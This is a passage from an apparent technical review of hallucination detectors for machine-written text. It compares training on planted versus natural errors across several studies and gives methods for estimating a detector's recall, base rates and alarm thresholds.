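Every version was trained with ordinary fine-tuning, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the RL4HS results. Writing out an analysis made a large difference. The lowest score, 20.6%, may exaggerate that difference, because the untrained model scored 23.8% with an example in its prompt. This suggests that the training run behind the lowest score went badly.

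On the six outside datasets, the model that wrote only reasons and corrections scored 64.5, only slightly above untrained Llama (62.4) and well below the full version (77.5). Finding the evidence for each sentence apparently helps more than explaining the verdict, as with the CLATTER prompt. The order of the output may partly explain this. InFi-Checker writes the evidence first, then states whether the document supports the sentence, and then gives its reason. The reason can therefore influence the error type but not that sentence's verdict, which has already been written.

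Bai and colleagues also tested for superficial cues by training Longformer, a much smaller model, on the same documents and summaries. It reached only 25.7% with seven labels, and they conclude that such cues can't explain InFi-Checker's performance. This evidence is limited, because Longformer labelled almost none of the correct summaries as correct and relied on a few labels, so it may have failed to learn the task. A larger model could still find patterns that Longformer missed.

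### Internal signals and written reasoning

Another way to find out what reasoning contributes is to compare it with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations instead of its words. Song, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared the two on answers by Qwen2.5-7B in *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency*. HaloScope and SAPLMA use internal states, while V-STaR checks the written reasoning. The scores are AUROC, where random guessing gets 50%.

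| Method | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | TriviaQA (trivia) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 79.3 | 81.5 | 70.4 |
| SAPLMA | 59.7 | 62.4 | 59.7 |
| V-STaR | 63.9 | 71.1 | 76.6 |
| Combined method | 84.0 | 85.7 | 79.2 |

HaloScope did better on factual questions, and V-STaR did better on mathematics. The same was true for answers by Llama-2-7B-Chat. This makes sense if a model's internal state partly indicates whether it has stored a fact, while written steps reveal mistakes in a calculation. Written steps may not reveal a false fact, because reasoning that starts from one can still be consistent.

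The table only partly supports Song and colleagues' view that the two kinds of method have opposite blind spots. HaloScope still scored 70.4 on mathematics, its supposed blind spot. SAPLMA, which also reads internal states, did about equally badly on all three tasks, so the contrast rests on one method of each kind. Differences between tasks also don't show that the methods miss different errors within a task. For Qwen, their combined method scored 2.6 to 4.7 points above the best single method. That gain could come from the methods complementing each other, or from the two parts the combined method adds, a check that infers the question from the answer and a classifier trained on labelled answers. A direct test would compare which individual errors each method misses.

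## Whether a detector trained on planted errors finds real ones

The most direct test of a detector's training is to run it on errors that nobody planted. Researchers got discouraging results from this test as early as 2021, two years after FactCC, the detector trained on rule-based swaps.

### An early warning from news summaries

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Tanya Goyal and Greg Durrett trained detectors on two kinds of planted error. They generated one kind with FactCC's rules and the other with a paraphrasing model, using its tenth-best paraphrase because they assumed a low-ranked one was more likely to add something false. They made 40,000 to 50,000 examples of each kind for CNN/Daily Mail summaries, which stay close to the article, and for the one-sentence XSum summaries, which reword it heavily.

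They fine-tuned a small language model on each set, using three detector designs. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy on new planted errors and on model-written summaries that people had labelled.

| Summaries | New planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 91–98% | 64–77% |
| XSum | 94–98% | 51–54% |

On XSum the detectors did barely better than guessing, despite near-perfect scores on planted errors.

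Goyal and Durrett read samples of the natural errors to find out why. In XSum summaries by the model BART, 60% of the errors added information that wasn't in the article, but FactCC's swaps take their replacements from the article. In CNN/Daily Mail summaries, most errors came from shortening or merging sentences. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were actually in hospital after a trip there.

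The training text treated as correct may also have contributed. For XSum, this text came from the dataset's reference summaries. Maynez and colleagues had found that about three quarters of these summaries contained unsupported or false details, which the detectors would have learned to accept.

Natural errors were much better training material when they came from the kind of text being checked. The best detector trained on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries reached 78.7%, but it needed annotators to mark which words were wrong. With only one verdict per summary, the detectors scored 65.6% and 70.9%. On CNN/Daily Mail, the 78.7% detector scored just 55.9%, while a detector trained on planted errors had scored 76.7%.

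### Errors that a newspaper had to correct

People and models make different mistakes. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied corrections published by their employer, the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei. Corrections are a convenient source of natural errors because they include both the wrong words and the right ones. The researchers sorted 234 corrections from 2020 to 2023 by type of error and wrote word-replacement rules to imitate the most suitable types.

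| Type of error | Corrections | Rule that imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 57 | A language model fills the gap with another name of the same kind |
| Whole phrase wrong | 30 | None |
| Wrong number, same number of digits | 29 | Insert a random number of that length |
| Wrong date | 24 | Change the day, month or year, the year by at most five |
| Right sound, wrong characters | 23 | Convert a person's name to phonetic script and back |
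| Word with a similar meaning | 18 | None |
| Wrong number of digits | 15 | Scale the number up or down |
| Word with the opposite meaning | 14 | Insert an antonym |
| Wrong unit or period | 11 | Insert a similar unit |
| Other words, and grammar | 13 | None |

Three of these types (wrong characters, wrong number of digits, and wrong unit or period) make up 21% of the corrections. Iwamoto and colleagues found only one such case among 620 wrong answers from two collections of model errors. The training data for a detector trained on model errors would therefore contain almost no examples of the types that account for a fifth of this newspaper's corrections.

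The training set had 47,329 altered texts, made by applying the rules to articles from 2015 to 2019, and 22,053 unaltered ones. The test set had 1,100 altered and 100 unaltered texts from December 2020. Because the test articles were published later, fine-tuning couldn't teach a model the news in them. But the altered texts in both sets were made with the same rules, so learning to recognize any trace the rules leave would still help a model on the test.

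The models had to put tags around the wrong words, without a document or a search engine to consult. The table gives word-level scores. The prompted models saw six worked examples.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 78.7 | 38.8 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-Swallow-8B, prompted | 45.0 | 6.2 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-Swallow-8B, fine-tuned | 49.2 | 28.7 | 36.2 |
| Gemma-4-8B, prompted | 51.6 | 8.6 | 14.7 |
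| Gemma-4-8B, fine-tuned | 56.7 | 21.1 | 30.8 |

Fine-tuning more than tripled the F1 of Qwen3-Swallow-8B, a Japanese version of Qwen3. Its recall rose steeply while its precision stayed about the same, so it wasn't just marking more words at random. These runs used LoRA on compressed weights. Training all the weights worked less well, and after that training Gemma answered most test cases with "There are no factual errors."

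### Which planted errors the models found

Iwamoto and colleagues also sorted the test errors by what a reader needs to notice them.

| What reveals the error | Example |
|---|---|
| The edit itself looks odd | Profits for "April to April" instead of April to September |
| The surrounding text | A chain that "decreased" from 306 shops to 693 |
| Knowledge of the world | President Obama's private banker, instead of President Trump's |
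| Hardly anything, even with such knowledge | A research firm's estimate of 31% instead of 24% |

Most of the test errors required outside knowledge to detect. GPT-5.4 and the fine-tuned Qwen3-Swallow-8B both did much worse on these than on errors visible from the surrounding text, where they did best. The paper reports a lead for the fine-tuned model only on errors where the edit itself looks odd.

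A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers repeated the training and testing on Wikinews articles, which anyone can download, and published an F1 score for each type of error.

| Planted error | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-Swallow-8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong characters | 40.8 | 49.0 |
| Wrong unit or period | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Wrong number of digits | 70.2 | 60.5 |
| Opposite meaning | 41.2 | 33.6 |
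| Wrong number | 37.3 | 23.5 |
| Wrong name | 43.7 | 22.0 |
| Wrong date | 34.0 | 16.0 |

Converting a name to phonetic script and back can produce an unusual spelling, and a wrong unit often gives an absurd quantity. Iwamoto and colleagues cite a record for the heaviest person that reads 635 grams instead of 635 kilograms. A date that is a few years off doesn't look odd in this way, and on such errors the fine-tuned model's score was less than half of GPT-5.4's.

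This suggests that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to notice odd results of the replacement rules. Some of that skill is useful on real text, where an adult weight of 635 grams would also be an error. But the model may be weak on dates and names because, with only 8 billion parameters, it has stored fewer facts than GPT-5.4, in which case it would do worse than GPT-5.4 after any training. Comparing the small model before and after fine-tuning at each difficulty level would help decide between these explanations, but the paper gives that breakdown only for GPT-5.4 and the fine-tuned model.

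### From 52.0 to 16.9

The researchers then turned 147 of the real corrections into test items. They chose errors in the running text that a word replacement could fix, so these had the same form as the planted ones. GPT-5.4's word-level F1 was 16.9 on the real errors and 52.0 on the planted ones. When it only had to pick out the sentence with the error, its F1 was 10.6 on the real errors and 43.8 on the planted ones.

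Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that real corrections involve more complex mistakes and depend on background knowledge that the article doesn't state. Selection probably matters too. A reporter and at least one editor would have caught most of the obvious errors before publication, but nobody has screened the random replacements in this way.

Only GPT-5.4 was tested on the real corrections, so nobody knows how much of the fine-tuned models' improvement would remain. The gains may well shrink more than GPT-5.4's score did, because the fine-tuned model was strongest on odd-looking edits, the kind an editor is most likely to catch.

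Qiu and colleagues found that 14 prompted models ranked almost the same on planted and natural errors in English text. This is consistent with the drop, because a model can come first on both kinds and still find far fewer of the natural ones. Their correlation was 0.95 for accuracy and 0.70 for recall.

Other detectors trained on planted errors, such as the fine-tuned HALUCHECK models and the InFi-Checker of Bai and colleagues, have also had mixed results on tests other than their own.

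### A case where planted errors were enough

The most encouraging result comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert errors, such as a false complaint that a paper lacks a comparison, into reviews that people had written for machine learning conferences. They trained a detector on only these planted errors and ran it on 1,161 unaltered NeurIPS reviews, where it found all 20 errors that experts had identified.

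One reason may be that everything except the planted errors matched the intended use. Real reviewers wrote the training reviews about real papers, and the detector could consult the paper. Existing general-purpose checkers did no better than chance at telling whether a whole review contained a planted error.

The set contained only 20 real errors, so a detector that found all of them could still have a true recall as low as about 83%. The detector also flagged 22.1% of the correct reviews, which is roughly 250 false alarms, or about 12 for every real error.

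### Nine fact-checking systems on four datasets

A detector can also fail because the subject or style of the text changes. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ran nine systems on four datasets with the same preparation. The datasets contain claims from the web (AVeriTeC), expert-written biomedical claims (SciFact), social media posts about the climate (ClimateCheck) and climate claims checked against Wikipedia (ClimateFEVER). The study compares fine-tuned and prompted models on unfamiliar text, though it isn't about planted errors. The table shows the accuracy of some of the systems.

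| System | Evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | None | 55.2% | 42.7% | 60.2% | 39.6% |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | None | 57.5% | 46.1% | 61.8% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | None | 64.0% | 47.0% | 53.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | Retrieved | 70.8% | 47.3% | 34.5% | 44.2% |
| SANCTUARY | Retrieved | 70.9% | 70.2% | 37.0% | 44.6% |

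SANCTUARY was the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking competition. The word-count classifier and Longformer learned from each dataset's own training claims and received no evidence.

ClimateCheck was the only dataset on which the fine-tuned models clearly beat the prompted models that were given evidence, with Longformer leading Llama by 27 points. A classifier that only counts words did almost as well as Longformer, so many of the labels must be predictable from the wording of the posts, as they are in FEVER. Longformer's lead is therefore not evidence that it was better at checking facts.

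Bad evidence lowered Llama's accuracy. Its search method put only about 6% of the relevant scientific abstracts in the top five results, and adding the retrieved text cut its accuracy from 53.9% to 34.5%. Some of this drop may come from the scoring. "Not enough information" is a reasonable answer when the retrieved text is unrelated to the claim, but it counts as wrong if the dataset's label is based on better evidence. Giving Llama the evidence annotators had chosen raised its accuracy by 14 to 22 points across the datasets and model sizes.

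Llama 3.1 is also an old model. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a sample of 55 ClimateCheck claims. Its accuracy was 69.1% without evidence, 60.0% with retrieved evidence and 70.9% with the annotators' evidence. Its macro F1 without evidence was 60.3, about the same as Longformer's 60.7 on the full test set. The sample is too small to rank the two models, but these results are no reason to expect a fine-tuned small model to beat a strong prompted one.

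No system did well on every dataset. SANCTUARY's macro F1 was 70.0 on SciFact but 31.5 on ClimateCheck, so a developer who had tested it only on SciFact would not have expected the lower score.

### Testing a detector before use

Suppose a publisher wants a detector to check machine-written biographies like the Curie passage. The test should start with real errors from those biographies. Corrections and readers' complaints are easy to collect, but they contain only the errors that someone noticed. The publisher also needs a random sample that people have checked in full, because only such a sample gives the base rate. If natural errors are too rare, the next best source is errors that a model makes by itself under conditions set up to provoke them, such as questions about obscure people. Belikova and Rykov class these as elicited errors. They can help estimate recall but not the base rate.

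Checking a random sample is expensive. Measuring a recall of 80% to within about eight points takes 100 errors, which at a base rate of 5% means reading about 2,000 biographies. A cheaper method is to check everything the detector flags and a random sample of the rest:

1. The detector flags 200 of 10,000 biographies. People check all 200 and find that 120 contain an error.
2. People check 500 of the 9,800 unflagged biographies and find 5 with an error.
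3. This implies about 98 missed errors in total (9,800 × 5/500).
4. Estimated recall is 120 / (120 + 98), or 55%.

Because step 2 found so few errors, the true recall could be between about 34% and 79%. A larger sample would narrow the range. A publisher that checked only the flagged biographies would learn that 60% of the alarms were right, but not how many errors the detector missed.

The second task is to hold out some types and sources of error from training, so that a detector can't score well just by recognizing familiar ones. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends tuning a detector on one dataset, testing it on another, and comparing it with naive classifiers. A detector trained on planted errors can be tested first on familiar types and sources of error, then on less familiar ones.

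| Test errors | Likely reason if the score first drops here |
|---|---|
| Same rules, new passages | The detector memorised training passages |
| A type left out of training, such as dates | It learned patterns specific to the other types |
| The same types, planted by another model | It learned one model's habits |
| Natural errors in another kind of text | It depends on how planted errors look, or on the style or subject |
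| Natural errors in the publisher's biographies | Its training doesn't match the intended use |

The fine-tuned Nikkei models have passed only the first of these tests. Each test should also include a word-count classifier as a baseline. Usmanova and colleagues advise against trusting a lead of less than five points over this baseline, because labels are noisy. When they had two Claude models review 40 wrong verdicts, both attributed 38% of them to mistaken or debatable labels.

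Developers should use natural errors, rather than planted ones, to decide when to stop training a detector. Goyal and Durrett found that accuracy on planted errors rose steadily during training while accuracy on natural errors fluctuated, so accuracy on planted errors could not be used to pick the version that best detected natural ones.

The threshold for raising an alarm should suit the true base rate, because a fine-tuned detector tends to reproduce the error rate of its training data. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) describes this in both directions. A detector trained on RAGTruth, where most responses contain little or no wrong text, marked too little. One trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the examples contain an error, marked too much. If the detector's probabilities are accurate at the true base rate, the best threshold depends only on the costs of the two kinds of mistake:

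> Flag the text if p > F / (F + M)

If missing an error is nine times as bad as checking a false alarm, a publisher should flag any claim with more than a 10% probability of being wrong. It should use one part of its sample of real text to choose the threshold and another to measure the results.

Those results should include the number of false alarms per 1,000 texts and per real error found, since these determine how much work the detector creates. The detector from Lin and colleagues would be worth using if someone can check a dozen false alarms to catch one bad review, but it would be useless for rejecting reviews automatically. People should also read some of the false alarms, because a few may be real errors that the annotators missed.

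Finally, the publisher should repeat the test when it changes the model that writes the biographies. Goyal and Durrett trained detectors on errors from some summarisers and tested them on another. For all four summarisers tested, these detectors scored within three points of detectors that had also been trained on the tested summariser's errors. But all of these summarisers had learned from the same XSum data, so they probably made similar mistakes. A new model from another company may make different ones, and if it makes fewer, the lower base rate will make a larger share of the alarms false. A new test is most needed if the developers trained the new model with the detector as its reward.
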